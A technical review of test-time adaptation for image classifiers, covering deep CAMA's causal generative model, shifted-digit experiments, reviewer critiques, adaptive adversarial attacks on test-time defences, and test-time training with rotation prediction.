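Bayes' rule turns a model of images given labels into a classifier:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

For a new image, deep CAMA draws one m from q(m | x). For each class c it then draws K styles z₁, …, z_K from q(z | x, y_c, m) and computes

score(c) = log Σₖ p(x | y_c, zₖ, m) p(y_c) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ | x, y_c, m)

Dividing by q corrects for the draws' bias towards styles that suit the image. A softmax then converts the scores into class probabilities. Every class uses the same m, so p(m) and q(m | x) would multiply all the classes by the same factor, and the formula can leave them out.

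When a 7 is shifted to the right and m captures the shift, the decoder can draw a 7 in the same position, so the score for "7" is high. If the sampled m makes the decoder draw centred digits instead, none of them will match the image, and the classifier may choose whichever one happens to overlap the strokes. Separating the manipulation from the label therefore helps only if the M networks have learned something about that manipulation.

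The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Each image needs K drawings for every class, so a task with ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need a hundred times as many drawings per image as one with ten digits.

### Fine-tuning without labels

At test time the label is missing too, so the model has to allow for every possible one. For each class, log p(x, y_c) is at least ELBO(x, y_c), and therefore p(x, y_c) is at least exp(ELBO(x, y_c)). Adding up the classes and taking the logarithm gives a lower bound on log p(x):

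ELBO(x) = log Σ_c exp(ELBO(x, y_c))

Fine-tuning maximises a mixture of this bound on the unlabelled test images D̃ and the earlier bound on labelled training images D:

β · mean over D of ELBO(x, y) + (1 − β) · mean over D̃ of ELBO(x)

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. In some experiments, Zhang and colleagues set m to zero for the training images in this objective too.

Fine-tuning changes only two networks, the one that estimates m from the image and the one that feeds m into the decoder. The networks for Y and Z and the merging network stay fixed. Tent also updates only a small part of its model, the normalisation parameters.

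The bound on unlabelled images depends on the model's own guesses, as its gradient shows:

∇ELBO(x) = Σ_c w_c ∇ELBO(x, y_c)

w_c = exp(ELBO(x, y_c)) / Σⱼ exp(ELBO(x, yⱼ))

Suppose an image has ELBOs of −100, −100.5 and −103 under three classes. Subtracting the largest value from each leaves 0, −0.5 and −3, and the exponentials of these are 1, 0.607 and 0.050. Dividing by their sum, 1.657, gives weights of about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The update therefore puts about 60% of its weight on explaining the image as the first class, whether or not that class is correct. A larger gap between the top two ELBOs would concentrate the weight further. If the second ELBO were −110, the first class would have a weight of about 0.95 and the second almost none.

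The update can still correct a wrong guess. Suppose the second class is the right one. The Y network is fixed, so the model cannot redefine what the first class looks like. As the M networks learn the shift from many images, the ELBO for the second class might rise to −90 while that for the first rises only to −97. The weight of the second class would then be above 0.99. This works only if modelling the manipulation better raises the ELBO more for the right class than for the wrong ones. It could fail if M also learned to change the shapes of digits, which is possible because M has 32 numbers and a shift needs only two.

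The labelled half of the objective gives some protection, since the M networks must still fit training images whose labels are known. But deep CAMA therefore needs its training data at test time, which most later work rules out. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes test-time adaptation as working without access to the original training data. The requirement is easy to meet for a small digit dataset, but a hospital that receives a trained model may have no right to see the patient records used to train it.

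### Why learning one manipulation should leave the others alone

The argument for deep CAMA's update rule rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the principle that the process behind a set of data consists of modules that "do not inform or influence each other". Changing one module does not change the others, and knowing one provides no information about another.

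Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes may be distributed quite differently in the two countries, but altitude has nearly the same effect on temperature in both because the effect depends on physics. A model that predicts temperature from altitude should therefore carry over between the countries, but one that predicts altitude from temperature lacks this stability because its predictions also depend on how many stations are at each altitude. They also hypothesize that small changes in the data usually affect only a few mechanisms.

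Moving the digits changes the distribution of M, but it doesn't change which strokes make a 7 or how people write. An ordinary classifier works from effect to cause, like the model that predicts altitude from temperature, and the part of it that the shift affects is not separate from the rest. Deep CAMA models the manipulation with separate networks, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning those networks on one manipulation should not make the model worse at handling others.

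Fine-tuning on horizontal shifts leaves the Y and Z networks fixed, so they produce the same output as before for any given label and style. But every prediction also goes through the two M networks, which fine-tuning changes, so the predicted label for a vertically shifted digit can change. The labelled training images discourage such changes for clean digits, but no term in the objective discourages them for vertically shifted ones.

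Deep CAMA also uses one variable M and one pair of networks for all manipulations, so fine-tuning on horizontal shifts could still overwrite earlier knowledge of vertical ones, as in an ordinary network. In experiments with models trained only on clean digits, fine-tuning on shifts in one direction left accuracy on the other almost unchanged. Those experiments cannot test for overwriting, because the models had no earlier knowledge of shifts to lose. Zhang and colleagues say that some applications may need a separate treatment for each type of manipulation, which they leave to future work.

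### Whether horizontal movement can teach vertical movement

If fine-tuning on horizontal shifts merely avoids harming performance on vertical ones, the transfer gain is zero. The gain would be positive only if learning about horizontal shifts helped with vertical ones. The second half of the principle, that one mechanism carries no information about another, counts against this.

Suppose a simplified decoder moves a digit u·m pixels horizontally and v·m pixels vertically, where u and v are lists of weights. Training it on digits shifted only horizontally adjusts u until u·m matches the observed shifts, and pushes v·m towards zero. Because these images contain no vertical shifts, the decoder cannot learn from them how to move a digit up or down.

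The real networks may share more than this. Like many ordinary digit classifiers, the network for q(m | x) has convolutional filters that could help with both directions and a flattened layer that limits the benefit. The merging network is another obstacle because, in a model trained on clean data, it has only drawn centred digits, and it stays fixed during fine-tuning. The M network has to find inputs that make it draw digits elsewhere, and finding the inputs that move a digit right may not help it find those that move a digit up.

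In a related experiment, *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017) applied ten transformations to MNIST digits: shifts of four pixels in eight directions, contrast inversion and added noise. It then trained ten small networks, called experts, to undo the transformations without information about which one each image had undergone. Another network scored how much each expert's output resembled an ordinary digit, and only the expert with the highest score trained on that image.

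In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one transformation, with a different expert for each of the eight directions. In the other three runs, one expert learned to undo two transformations and another learned to undo none. The experts' corrections raised a standard digit classifier's accuracy on the transformed images from 40% to nearly the 99% it reached on the originals. Parascandolo and colleagues say the experts specialised because the tasks are independent, so getting better at one does not make an expert better at another.

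The experts transferred to new objects. When Parascandolo and colleagues tested them on letters from other alphabets, each expert still applied its usual correction. But each expert can make only that correction, so one that always moves its input to the left cannot fix a letter that is too high.

Other details suggest that related directions do have something in common. In a typical run, one expert handled both left and down-left shifts for about 750 steps before another took over one of them. With only six experts for the ten transformations, one handled left, down-left and up-left together. The classifier's accuracy on the corrected digits never went above 72% in that run, so sharing experts reduced accuracy. The experiment did not measure transfer gain, because every direction was in the training data.

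Horizontal and vertical shifts are not independent under the formal definition that Parascandolo and colleagues use. Under that definition, two mechanisms are independent if knowing the shortest program for one does not allow a shorter program for the other. A program can shift an image vertically by swapping its rows and columns, applying the horizontal shift and swapping them back. The swap takes very few instructions, so the two shifts share most of their description. A network can benefit from this only if its weights also treat rows and columns alike, and nothing in deep CAMA makes its M networks do so.

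### The dispute over the causal notation

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the deep CAMA paper, *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), published its reviews. The meta-reviewer found the causal aspect "somewhat decorative" and argued that all the causal notions could be removed from the paper. The model never uses these notions to compute the effect of a real intervention or to answer a question about what would have happened otherwise. Reviewer 1 described the model as a conditional variational autoencoder, a standard type of image generator that takes a label as input, with its hidden variables split into two groups.

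Zhang and colleagues concede the mathematical point in the paper itself. No arrow leads into M in their causal diagram, so setting m to zero and observing that it is zero have the same consequences:

p(x, y | do(m = 0)) = p(x, y | m = 0)

The two would differ if the label influenced the manipulation. Suppose people tend to slant 7s more than other digits. A slant would then be evidence for a 7, unless somebody added it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving any link between Y and M out of the model. When the training data is clean and shifts are applied regardless of the label, no such link exists, so the notation doesn't change the calculations for shifted digits.

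Their case is better for a second version of the model, which handles tables of measurements. Suppose Y is an illness, X a set of test results, A the patient's age and C a medicine that also affects the results. The model computes

p(y | a, x, c) ∝ p(y | a) p(x | y, c)

The formula does not depend on how many patients take the medicine, so it still holds at a hospital that prescribes it more often. Here someone has to decide which measurements are causes and which are effects, and a mistake changes the formula. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately assigned some variables in synthetic data to the wrong role, accuracy fell, and it fell further as they misassigned more.

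For images, the causal view mainly provides a reason for choosing which networks to update. The same rule could be stated without it: fine-tune the M networks and freeze the rest. Reviewer 1 doubted that the split between Z and M is responsible for the gains. Nothing in the training objective prevents Z from also storing information about the manipulation. In response to the reviews, Zhang and colleagues added comparisons with two other models with hidden variables, and Reviewer 1 noted that all three had very similar accuracy on vertical shifts. The reviewer recommended giving the other two the same fine-tuning, but only deep CAMA was fine-tuned in the published comparison, so the benefit of the model's structure cannot be separated from the benefit of fine-tuning.

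The NeurIPS meta-reviewer was also concerned that deep CAMA scored below 50% on clean CIFAR-10 images, because a model may look robust simply by having little accuracy to lose. This weakens comparisons with an ordinary network, but it matters less for the same-shift and transfer gains, which compare the model with itself before fine-tuning. Two other reviewers singled out the fine-tuning step as new or promising, and the meta-reviewer concluded that the paper's merits outweighed its problems.

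Liu and colleagues later used a causal argument without a model that generates images. Their method makes several altered copies of each test image and finds the directions in which the network's internal representation varies most between them. It treats these directions as irrelevant to the label and removes them. Suppose the removed directions contribute −3 to the score for the correct class and the rest contribute +2. The total of −1 gives the wrong answer, but removing the first part leaves +2, which gives the right one. If the removed directions had instead carried evidence for the correct class, removing them could have caused an error. The result therefore depends on the developers using their knowledge of the manipulation to choose alterations that leave the relevant features intact.

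### When a shifted image still reveals its class

The independence principle does not guarantee that a model can recover the label from a manipulated image. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author, Kun Zhang, with deep CAMA, derives conditions under which it can. The paper writes an image as x = g(c, s), where c determines the label and s covers changes that do not affect the label. The model has a labelled training set and a single test image whose s lies outside the range seen in training.

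The answer depends on how many pixels s can affect. Changes in camera angle or an object's position can alter every pixel, and Kong and colleagues call them dense shifts. For these, they prove that a model can recover c if s is close enough to the training data:

distance from s to the training range ≤ D / (2J)

D is the smallest distance between images of the correct class and images of any other class at the edge of the training range. J is the most an image can change when s changes by one unit. If D is 12 and J is 2, the test image can be up to 12 / (2 × 2) = 3 units outside the range.

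The bound comes from considering an image that could be produced from training images of two different classes by changing s. The two changes must together cover the distance D between the classes. Each unit of change covers a distance of at most J, so at least one of the changes must be D / (2J) or more. If the true change is smaller than that, the change from the wrong class must be larger, so choosing the class that needs the smallest change gives the right answer.

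Sparse shifts affect only some of the pixels, as when a cow appears against an unfamiliar background. Kong and colleagues prove that c is recoverable under such shifts, no matter how extreme, if two conditions hold. The untouched pixels must be enough to identify c, so the result does not cover a corruption that hides the top stroke of a 7 and makes it look like a 1. These pixels must also depend on one another in a way that lets the model distinguish them from the background.

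Both results assume that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that g is invertible, so that no information about c or s is lost. A digit shifted partly out of the frame violates the second assumption.

The experiments support the theory only in part. On synthetic data with two classes, Kong and colleagues' method reached 69 to 78% accuracy on dense shifts and 70 to 76% on sparse ones, compared with 45 to 59% for a model trained only on the source data. But accuracy on dense shifts was 69% at a distance of 18 and 72% at 30, so it did not show the expected decline over that range. Each figure comes from 50 test images, so the standard error is about six points. A test of Tent on CIFAR-10 fits the theory better. Errors rose sharply with stronger noise when the noise covered a large block of the image, but hardly changed when it covered a small one. A small block also hides less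 of the object, which could explain the result without the theory.

Moving a digit is a dense shift, so the distance condition applies. Suppose the training digits are all centred and a test digit has moved up by six pixels, which puts it six pixels outside the training range. If a model could extend that range by adapting to horizontal shifts of up to eight pixels, the test digit would still be six pixels outside it, because the nearest position in the range would still be the centre. For a digit that has moved six pixels up and six to the right, the distance would fall from about 8.5 pixels to 6. On this reading, adapting to horizontal shifts should help with some diagonal shifts but not with purely vertical ones.

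## What the shifted-digit experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested deep CAMA mainly on MNIST digits that they had moved vertically or horizontally. They plot accuracy against the size of the shift but give almost no exact figures, so only the direction of each effect is clear. The shifts range from 0 to 0.9, apparently as a fraction of the image's height or width. MNIST images are 28 pixels across, so a shift of 0.5 would be 14 pixels. The digit fits in a central box about 20 pixels across, which leaves a margin of about four pixels on each side. Unless the pixels wrap round to the opposite side, strokes therefore start to leave the frame at shifts of about 0.15, and no classifier could recover every digit at the largest shifts.

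### Ordinary networks trained on one direction

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same ordinary network on three sets of digits. One set contained only centred digits, another added vertically shifted digits, and another added horizontally shifted ones. The network had four fully connected hidden layers and no convolutional filters, so it had to learn to recognise a stroke separately at each position.

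The network trained only on centred digits failed on digits shifted far in either direction. Adding vertically shifted digits to the training data raised accuracy on vertical shifts but lowered it on horizontal ones, and adding horizontally shifted digits did the opposite. If we treat the network trained on centred digits as the source model, training on each kind of shift gave a positive same-shift gain and a negative transfer gain.

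Zhang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the shift in the training data. The layout of the pixels may explain how it happens. Vertical shifts bring many different strokes into the middle columns of the image but leave the outer columns almost empty. The network could then learn to tell these strokes apart partly by what lies above and below them in the same columns. When a digit moves sideways, different strokes fall in the middle columns and some of the digit lies outside them, so the newly learned rules can lead the network to choose the wrong class.

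A wider network, with up to 1,024 units in a layer instead of 512, overfitted about as much. In a network with four convolutional layers, adding vertical shifts clearly lowered accuracy on horizontal shifts, but adding horizontal shifts changed accuracy on vertical shifts very little. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Biscione and Bowers's results make either outcome plausible, because convolution alone did not make most of their networks tolerant of shifts, and training at a single position could reduce the tolerance a network already had.

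The convolutional network also lost accuracy on both vertical and horizontal shifts when Zhang and colleagues added whitened digits to its training data. Whitening removes the correlations between pixels and has nothing to do with position. Training on one manipulation does not always reduce accuracy on another, though. When Dodge and Karam fine-tuned pretrained networks on noise or blur, scores on the other distortion barely changed.

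### Deep CAMA trained on centred digits

Zhang and colleagues then trained deep CAMA only on centred digits and fine-tuned it, without labels, on test digits shifted vertically, horizontally or in both directions. The table compares its accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on vertical shifts | Accuracy on horizontal shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical shifts | Higher | About the same |
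| Horizontal shifts | About the same | Higher |
| Both | Higher | Higher |

Before fine-tuning, deep CAMA did only slightly better than the ordinary network on vertical shifts. Zhang and colleagues claim only that generative models without fine-tuning are competitive on unseen manipulations. Almost all of deep CAMA's advantage on shifted digits therefore comes from fine-tuning.

In the main text, Zhang and colleagues write that deep CAMA "generalizes to *unseen* vertical shifts" after fine-tuning on horizontal ones. In the appendix, they report that when they fine-tune on vertical shifts and test on horizontal ones, the curves with and without fine-tuning overlap. Someone who read only these two passages could conclude that learning transfers from horizontal to vertical shifts but not the other way.

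The reply to the reviewers cites the plot for vertical shifts, where the curves also overlap, as evidence that fine-tuning does no harm. Both transfer gains are therefore about zero, and the difference between them is in the wording. "Generalizes" here means that the model kept the accuracy it already had. The paper's conclusion goes further, stating that when manipulated data are available, "robustness increases for both seen and unseen manipulation". For models trained on centred digits, the plots support this only for manipulations the model has seen.

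We would expect a transfer gain of zero if fine-tuning on horizontal shifts taught the M networks nothing about vertical movement. The ordinary networks did worse, but the two results are hard to compare because those networks saw labelled shifted digits during training and all their weights could change, whereas Deep CAMA saw unlabelled ones after training and only two of its networks could change. Freezing most of an ordinary network might also have limited its loss of accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this. Deep CAMA's accuracy also had little room to fall at large shifts, where it was already low.

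Fine-tuning on vertical and horizontal shifts together improved accuracy on both. A single pair of M networks can therefore represent both, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why fine-tuning on one direction did not help with the other. If the two kinds of shift arrived one after the other, the model might forget the first while learning the second. Zhang and colleagues leave sequences of manipulations to future work.

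### How much data fine-tuning needed

By default, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on half of the shifted test set, or 5,000 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits. They also tried amounts from 1% to 100% and found that 1%, or 100 digits, was enough to learn the vertical shift. In the appendix, either using a smaller M network in the decoder or setting m to zero for the clean training images during fine-tuning gave much the same result.

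A hundred digits is about ten per class. That may be enough because every digit moves in the same way, so the M networks can learn about the shift from all ten classes at once. The objective also includes labelled training images, so the method needs few new images but more data overall. One reviewer asked how much computation the method needs, and the reply was that fine-tuning adds little time because it uses so few images.

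It is unclear from the description of the experiments whether the digits used for fine-tuning were also scored. They must have been when fine-tuning used the whole test set. The default setting uses half of the test set for fine-tuning, so the score could come from the other half or from the whole set.

The result with 1% of the data largely settles this concern for shifts. At most 100 of the 10,000 scored digits could have been in the fine-tuning set, and correcting all 100 would have raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Any visible improvement must therefore come mostly from digits the model was not fine-tuned on. The 1% result is the paper's best evidence that what the model learns about a shift carries over to new images with that shift.

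It is less clear whether learning carries over between shifts of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues write that they fine-tuned on data "with the same shift" as the test data, which seems to mean they adapted the model separately at each point on the curve. If so, the experiment does not test whether fine-tuning on shifts of 0.3 helps with shifts of 0.7.

### Deep CAMA trained on shifted digits

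In another set of experiments, deep CAMA was also trained on shifted digits, with a shift range of 0.5. Training on vertical shifts made it much more accurate on them, even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved accuracy further, especially on the largest shifts, some of which were outside the training range.

After training on horizontal shifts, deep CAMA kept its accuracy on vertical ones, and fine-tuning on vertical shifts then raised it. The results were the same with the directions swapped. The training results are better evidence for the model's design than the fine-tuning results. They allow a fairer comparison with ordinary networks, because training included labelled, shifted digits for both kinds of model. All of deep CAMA's networks were also free to change during training, so freezing cannot explain why its accuracy on the other direction did not fall.

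The shifted-digit experiments do not show which part of Deep CAMA's design matters. Unlike an ordinary network, Deep CAMA separates the manipulation from the style and must generate the whole image. Training a generative model with a single set of hidden variables on the same shifted digits would help distinguish the effects of these two differences, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that test.

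There are also no reported results for a model trained on vertical shifts, fine-tuned on horizontal ones and then tested on vertical ones. These would show whether fine-tuning the M networks can overwrite what they learned earlier.

### Tables of measurements

Zhang and colleagues also tested the version of deep CAMA for tables of measurements. They could not find real data with a known causal structure, so they generated 1,000 rows and used 450 for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. Each row has five numbers A that influence the label, five other numbers C, and ten measurements X that depend on the label and C.

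The label is one of five classes. To choose it, they apply the function

g(a) = 0.2a² − 0.8a

to each of the five numbers in A and pick the position with the highest result, with some noise. A value of −1 gives 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, while a value of 1 gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Since they draw the numbers from a normal distribution, the label is nearly always the position of the lowest number, apart from the noise.

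One test added a constant to C and let the change carry through to X. An ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply as the constant grew, but deep CAMA stayed much more accurate without any fine-tuning. Another test shifted only X, as might happen if one clinic's patients rated the same pain higher than another's. Deep CAMA was again more accurate than the ordinary network, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy further without lowering it on unshifted rows. Shifting the numbers down instead of up gave similar results.

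These data suit deep CAMA unusually well. Zhang and colleagues generated them from the same causal diagram they built into the model. Neither test changed A, which determines the label apart from noise, and deep CAMA has a separate network for predicting the label from A. The ordinary network received all 20 numbers as one list and had to learn which ones were reliable.

Deep CAMA still beat the ordinary network when its diagram was slightly wrong, treating a few of the measurements in X as if they belonged to C. A harsher test swapped variables between the two groups. With one pair swapped, the model remained competitive with the version with the correct diagram, but with more pairs swapped it became much less robust. When a reviewer asked how a user could avoid such mistakes, the researchers suggested working closely with subject experts or choosing a suitable algorithm to infer the diagram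 from data.

With only 500 test rows, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so small differences between the curves mean little. The experiments that shift X provide some evidence that fine-tuning works on data other than images. But in these experiments Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune on one kind of shift and test on another, so the results do not measure a transfer gain.

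### What the reviewers questioned

In the published reviews of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, Reviewer 3 objected that most of the experiments used toy tasks. Reviewer 4 agreed that the datasets were limited but thought the variety of experiments largely made up for it. MNIST is particularly easy for a model that has to generate its input, because a digit is a few light strokes on a black background.

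Photographs are much harder to generate than digits. Deep CAMA's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was below 50%, so Zhang and colleagues used only two of the ten classes, airplanes and frogs. On clean images from these classes, deep CAMA reached 88.85%, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary convolutional network with twice as many channels. The paper's meta-reviewer guessed that even classic methods such as logistic regression might do better on the full ten classes. The digit results therefore don't show how deep CAMA would compare with methods tested on CIFAR-10-C.

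Reviewer 3 also suspected that an ordinary network could handle both kinds of shift if its training data contained both, and wanted to see deep CAMA beat such a network. The researchers did not add this comparison. They agreed that ordinary networks can be robust to attacks they have trained on, but argued that deep CAMA's advantage is in handling unanticipated manipulations. This fairly describes the method's purpose, but suitable training is a simpler remedy when digits are expected to move. Biscione and Bowers found that an ordinary network can learn to tolerate shifts this way.

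Reviewer 2 asked how deep CAMA compares with invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for features whose link to the label stays the same across several datasets. According to the reply, a model trained by invariant risk minimisation on centred digits and digits moved halfway to the left would very probably fail on digits moved halfway to the right. The paper does not test deep CAMA this way, though it would be a good test because left and right shifts are more alike than horizontal and vertical ones.

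Reviewer 4 argued that the failures on shifted digits were due as much to network design as to the task. Networks built to find objects anywhere in a photograph, for example, should have little trouble with an off-centre digit. Deep CAMA's developers agreed that some designs handle shifts better, but replied that each design helps only with particular manipulations, and that their own convolutional network had still overfitted to the shift it was trained on. Both points are reasonable. Experiments with shifts alone cannot show that deep CAMA's approach extends to manipulations for which no suitable network design exists.

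The two models added at Reviewer 1's request, a conditional variational autoencoder and a deep variational information bottleneck, were not fine-tuned. The meta-reviewer wanted comparisons with established methods for making networks robust, and asked how much the results depend on the random draws of m and z that deep CAMA uses to classify an image.

The deep CAMA team submitted code with its paper and promised to release it. No independent replication or extension of deep CAMA appears to have been published since, so the evidence on shifted digits still comes from one group.

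### Attacks on deep CAMA

Zhang and colleagues also tested deep CAMA on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image in order to cause a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method makes one such change:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the classifier's error on image x with correct label y. Each pixel's value changes by ε in whichever direction increases the error. If ε is 0.1, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.3 or 0.5. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

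On MNIST, deep CAMA trained on clean digits was much more accurate under both attacks than the ordinary network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points. On the airplanes and frogs, where training included images with Gaussian noise, fine-tuning added 5 to 8 points in most cases but did not help against PGD with ε = 0.2. Accuracy on clean images did not fall in either experiment. Fine-tuning also helped on the synthetic measurements, where Zhang and colleagues allowed the attacks to change only X and C.

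The gains on the attacks are weaker evidence than the results on shifts, although they look larger. Fine-tuning used all the attacked test images, so the model was scored only on images it had already adapted to. There is also no report of fine-tuning on one attack and testing on the other, so the results show a gain only when both use the same attack.

The largest attacks on MNIST are hard to interpret. The tests went up to ε = 0.5 on pixels that range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which allows an attacker to set every pixel to 0.5 and leave a plain grey square. No classifier could then do better than chance, about 10%. Accuracy well above that would mean the attack had failed to find the most damaging change.

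A more general problem is the order of events. Zhang and colleagues describe measuring accuracy on the attacked images before and after fine-tuning. This suggests that they attacked the original model, fine-tuned it on the results and then scored it on the same images. The attacker had no chance to respond. Let θ be the model's weights before fine-tuning. The attack looks for the change δ that gives

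max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)

But the model that classifies the image has different weights, θ′, which themselves depend on the attacked images. An attacker who knew about the fine-tuning would look for

max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ′(x + δ))

Here θ′(x + δ) stands for the weights after fine-tuning on attacked images, so the attacker has to work out how each change would affect both the fine-tuning and the prediction. This takes more computation, but the attacker can find changes that fine-tuning does not repair.

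Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks fall outside the manipulations for which they designed the model. Unlike a shift, which is unrelated to the digit's identity, an attack uses the correct label to decide how to change the image, and may even change what the correct label should be. This dependence on the label also makes the gain from fine-tuning harder to interpret. If the changes to a 3 differ systematically from those to an 8, the M networks could learn to identify the digit from the changes themselves. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens in deep CAMA, but it does happen in a later defence.

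### Test-time defences under stronger attacks

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine methods, not including Deep CAMA, that adjust the image or the network at test time. They assumed that the attacker knew about the adjustment and had access to the network's weights. For all but one method, they let the attack change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255.

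The table gives results for five of the nine, as the percentage of attacked images classified correctly. The last column gives the same network's results without the test-time step.

| What the defence does at test time | Originally reported | Re-evaluated | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the image until two augmented copies get similar outputs | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
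| Alters the image until a second network rates it as clean | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Alters the image by comparing its augmented copies with other images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Increases the network's confidence in its first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

All nine defences did worse than originally reported, and four lost more than half of their reported accuracy. Five of the nine had been added to networks already trained to resist attacks. None of these five improved its network, and four made it worse.

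The original overestimates had different causes. The defence in the top row changes the image in several steps. Croce and colleagues calculated the gradient at each step and averaged the results, which pushed all the intermediate images towards a wrong answer and reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 3.7%. The defence in the bottom row only raises the network's confidence in its existing answer, which makes gradients hard for an attacker to use but cannot correct the answer. When Croce and colleagues switched to an attack that needs only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

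One problem was that a standard software package, by default, returned the original image whenever an attack failed. Researchers who attacked a robust network and passed the results to a defended one were therefore testing the defended network mostly on clean images. For one defence, keeping the failed attacks reduced accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%, below the undefended network's 53.9%.

Croce and colleagues recommend several kinds of attack for each defence, including at least one designed for it. If the defence uses random draws, as deep CAMA does, the attacker should average over them or fix them. An attack adapted to the defence should do more damage than one that is not, and if it does not, the attack is probably flawed.

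These results do not show that deep CAMA's gains would disappear. The defence that removes noise with a generative model still raised accuracy from 0.0% to 33.7%, about half the reported improvement, and like deep CAMA it protected a network not trained against attacks. None of the nine defences fine-tunes the part of a generative classifier that handles manipulations. But the reported results overestimated all nine defences because they came from weaker attacks than those Croce and colleagues used, and Zhang and colleagues tested deep CAMA only with standard attacks.

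More recent work has found the same pattern with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The defence in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) alters the attacked image to counteract the attack. In the main tests, the attacker is assumed to know the model's weights but not what happens at test time. The defence raised average accuracy in these tests by 36.47 percentage points on images attacked with a strength of 1/255.

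*ATAC* (2025) corrects CLIP's internal representation of the image instead. It flips and rotates the image to make five copies, and if their representations differ from the original's in a consistent direction, it moves the original's representation in that direction. Across 13 datasets, average accuracy was 80.94% on attacked images but only 60.20% on clean ones, even though attacks are meant to make images harder to classify. According to *ATAC*, this happens because the attacker uses the correct label to push the image away from the right class, so the direction of the push reveals where that class is.

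Further tests supported this. On six datasets, accuracy under the usual attack was 81.36%. It fell to 54.13% when the attacker stopped as soon as the model made a mistake, which leaves a weaker trace of the label, and to 35.44% when the attacker pushed the model toward a particular wrong class instead of away from the right one.

*ATAC* also tests each defence against attacks that take it into account. On a second group of six datasets, the most damaging of these attacks reduced the method's accuracy from 76.67% to 7.21%. The same kind of test reduced the accuracy of the earlier counterattack defence from 16.46% to 1.28%. Both methods kept a little of their benefit, but testing them against attackers who didn't know about the defence had exaggerated that benefit roughly tenfold.

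Researchers still publish headline results against attackers who do not know about the defence. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) adjust the correction's strength for each image and report about 60% accuracy for attacks from 1/255 to 16/255. They generate the attacks before applying the defence, so the attacker cannot respond to it.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is closer to test-time fine-tuning, since it protects methods such as Tent that update the model on incoming images. In its main tests, the attacks come from a separate network and do not use gradients from the model under attack. With Tent, the defence scored 73.10% under one type of attack and 73.31% under another, so its benefit does not depend on a single attack method. The paper also studies attacks aimed directly at the defended model, but limits its claims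 to attacks from a separate network and describes defence against an attacker who knows how the method works as an open challenge.

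## Test-time training with a self-supervised task

Deep CAMA learns from an unlabelled image by trying to reproduce its pixels. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an ordinary classifier an easier task. They rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle. The rotation serves as the label, so nobody has to label the image by hand. A task whose labels come from the data in this way is called self-supervised.

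### How the network learns from a test image

The network has the shape of a Y. A shared trunk of early layers turns the image into features, one branch uses the features to classify the image, and another uses them to predict the rotation. Let θ_e be the weights of the trunk, θ_m those of the classification branch and θ_s those of the rotation branch. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

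mean over training images of [l_m(x, y; θ_e, θ_m) + l_s(x; θ_e, θ_s)]

Here l_m is the classification loss and l_s the rotation loss. A test image has no label y, so only the rotation loss is available. Each update changes the trunk:

θ_e′ = θ_e − η ∇l_s(x; θ_e, θ_s)

The network then classifies the upright image with the updated trunk and the unchanged classification branch. To tell that a dog is upside down, the trunk has to pick out features such as its head and legs. If noise hides these features, an update that makes them easier to find may also help classification.

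This method requires a source model that already has a trained rotation branch, whereas Tent works on an existing classifier. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off, because methods prepared during training depend on how relevant the extra task is, while methods for existing models have a less reliable training signal.

Sun and colleagues tested two versions. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of one image, classifies that image and then resets the trunk. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the update, on the assumption that successive images have the same shift or that the shift changes slowly.

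Resetting the network after every image erases what it learned from shift A before an image with shift B arrives, so the transfer gain is zero. Training on one shift could help or harm performance on another only in the online version.

### Results on corruptions, video and new photographs

The table gives accuracy in percent. The source model is the network trained on both tasks, before any test-time update. The figures for CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are averages over the 15 corruption types at severity 5.

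| Test images | Trained on classification only | Source model | Reset after each image | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 65.4 | 66.7 | 69.0 | 79.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 13.4 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 33.7 |
| Video frames, 30 classes | 62.7 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Video frames, 7 classes | 41.4 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 84.1 | not reported |
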